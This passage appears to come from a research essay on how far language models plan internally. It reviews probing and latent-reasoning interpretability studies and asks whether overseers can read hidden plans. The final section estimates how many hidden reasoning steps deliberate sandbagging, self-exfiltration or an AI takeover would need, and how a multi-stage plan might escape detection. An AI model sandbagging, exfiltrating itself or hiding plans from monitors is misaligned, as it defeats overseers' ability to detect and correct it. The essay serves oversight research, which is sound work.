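Information about a later word can also be present without the model using it. *Where's the Plan?* reports that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in many models. The researchers replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, but in the other models it had almost no effect. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

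Models that reason in writing also seem to plan only a short way ahead. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on two models across 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model goes through a list of digits to determine whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times. For the model they had trained on these tasks, the probe predicted the answer with 51% accuracy after the second-to-last digit, which is about chance, and 97% after the last. The whole list was in the prompt, so the model could have worked out the answer earlier, but the probe detected no sign that it had.

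On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes sometimes detected the answer within the first few tokens. Xu, Yu and colleagues consider this a rough impression rather than the result of a plan, because these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without written reasoning. When they tried to predict the upcoming tokens instead of the answer, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

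These short horizons don't show how far a model could plan. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon depended on the task. They trained small models and measured how much information the activations before the first output token shared with the states that produced later tokens. On text from an invented grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. On puzzles about finding a path between towns, it stayed high along the route. On the shorter puzzles, it was even higher for the second town on the route than for the first, which resembles working backward from the goal.

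The activations also carried information about a second correct route that the model didn't choose. These measures are relative, so they can't be converted into a number of planned steps. But they suggest that a model looks further ahead when training requires it, as the chess network does. Models may look only a short way ahead in ordinary writing because it seldom requires more.

### Whether a plan that resists errors is easier to read

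Premise 1 concerns only plans that overseers miss, and a long plan might be hard to miss. To keep a result such as "Hazel" intact over many steps, a network needs redundant copies and a wide margin between "Hazel" and the alternatives. The copies should give an observer several chances to read the result, and the margin should let even a crude probe tell "Hazel" from "Fern". Because the next layer has to use the result, the activations must also contain it in a form that a single layer can read. By this argument, longer hidden plans should be easier to decode.

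The objection is that an observer, unlike the next layer, hasn't learned the code. In Zlokapa and colleagues' error-correcting code, for example, someone who didn't know the spacings wouldn't recognize 100 in the fractions 0.09, 0.69 and 0.88. Both the argument and the objection are inferences, and no published experiment seems to have directly tested whether language models become easier to read as they get better at correcting errors.

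Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) provide indirect evidence on this question in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, a study of small Coconut and CODI models. They converted each vector the model fed back into itself into its ten most likely tokens, then searched these tokens for a complete solution to the arithmetic problem. They found one in 65% to 93% of the cases where the model answered correctly, depending on the model, and less often where it answered incorrectly.

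They also developed a method that doesn't require knowing the solution. It proposes steps, then changes the prompt to check whether the vectors change as they should if the model used those steps. The method confirmed a solution for most of the right answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. This fits the idea that working plans are readable. But these models had learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble words.

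Two other papers differ on how much of such reasoning people can recover. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map reconstructs the written steps from the vectors with high fidelity. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) argues that the usual way of converting vectors into tokens recovers only fragments. Its own model has a decoder that turns the vectors into text, but all the intermediate results appeared in the right order for only about half of the questions, which was still more often than in the comparison models. The test was stricter than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's because, for the comparison models, it counted only the most likely token for each vector.

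Researchers have also decoded plans in a network that never learned from words. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its hidden state, where high activity at a square means that it will push a box there in a certain direction. It extends plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it deletes the last few steps of a plan that fails. Nobody had designed these multi-step plans to be readable, but the researchers knew the game and could compare the activations with the board.

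A reliable code can be unfamiliar to an observer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Each neuron represents the numbers as points on a wave and gives a biased vote for the answer. The biases largely cancel when the network adds up many votes, so the result can be perfectly accurate. This code has the redundancy that the argument requires, but an observer looking for digits wouldn't find them. Researchers did work out the code, which suggests that an unfamiliar code is more likely to slow an observer down than to stop her from reading it.

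The location of the noise may affect whether resisting it produces a recognisable code. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple networks whose layers only multiply and add. Networks that resist noise in their inputs can still represent the same task in very different ways, but resistance to noise in the weights leads to representations that reflect the task. Errors that build up in a latent state are a different kind of noise, so the result doesn't establish whether resisting them would produce a recognisable code. It does show that robustness alone doesn't guarantee a code that observers would recognise from other networks.

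### How long a harmful plan would have to be

Nobody has measured how many dependent steps a harmful act requires. Subramani, who tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of facts, offers guesses but says he doesn't know how to carry out such acts himself.

| Act | Subramani's guess |
|---|---|
| Simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | about 0 to 3 hops |
| Sandbagging that people can't detect despite trying many techniques | a moderate to high number |
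| Self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control) or an AI takeover | a lot |

Astra managed roughly four to five hops without writing anything down. If the first guess is right, a hidden plan can already be long enough for simple sandbagging, and no plausible limit from accumulating errors would prevent it. Premise 1 is therefore probably false for the simplest harmful acts.

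For acts with many stages, the guesses don't distinguish the total number of steps from the number that must be planned in one computation. A takeover might require thousands of steps, but a model could get feedback on many of them before choosing the next. The length of its hidden plans would matter only for choices it couldn't undo and had to get right before any feedback arrived. Premise 1 is most plausible for acts that consist largely of such choices. An act spread over many stages would instead leave a long record of actions, and overseers would have to recognise its purpose from that record.
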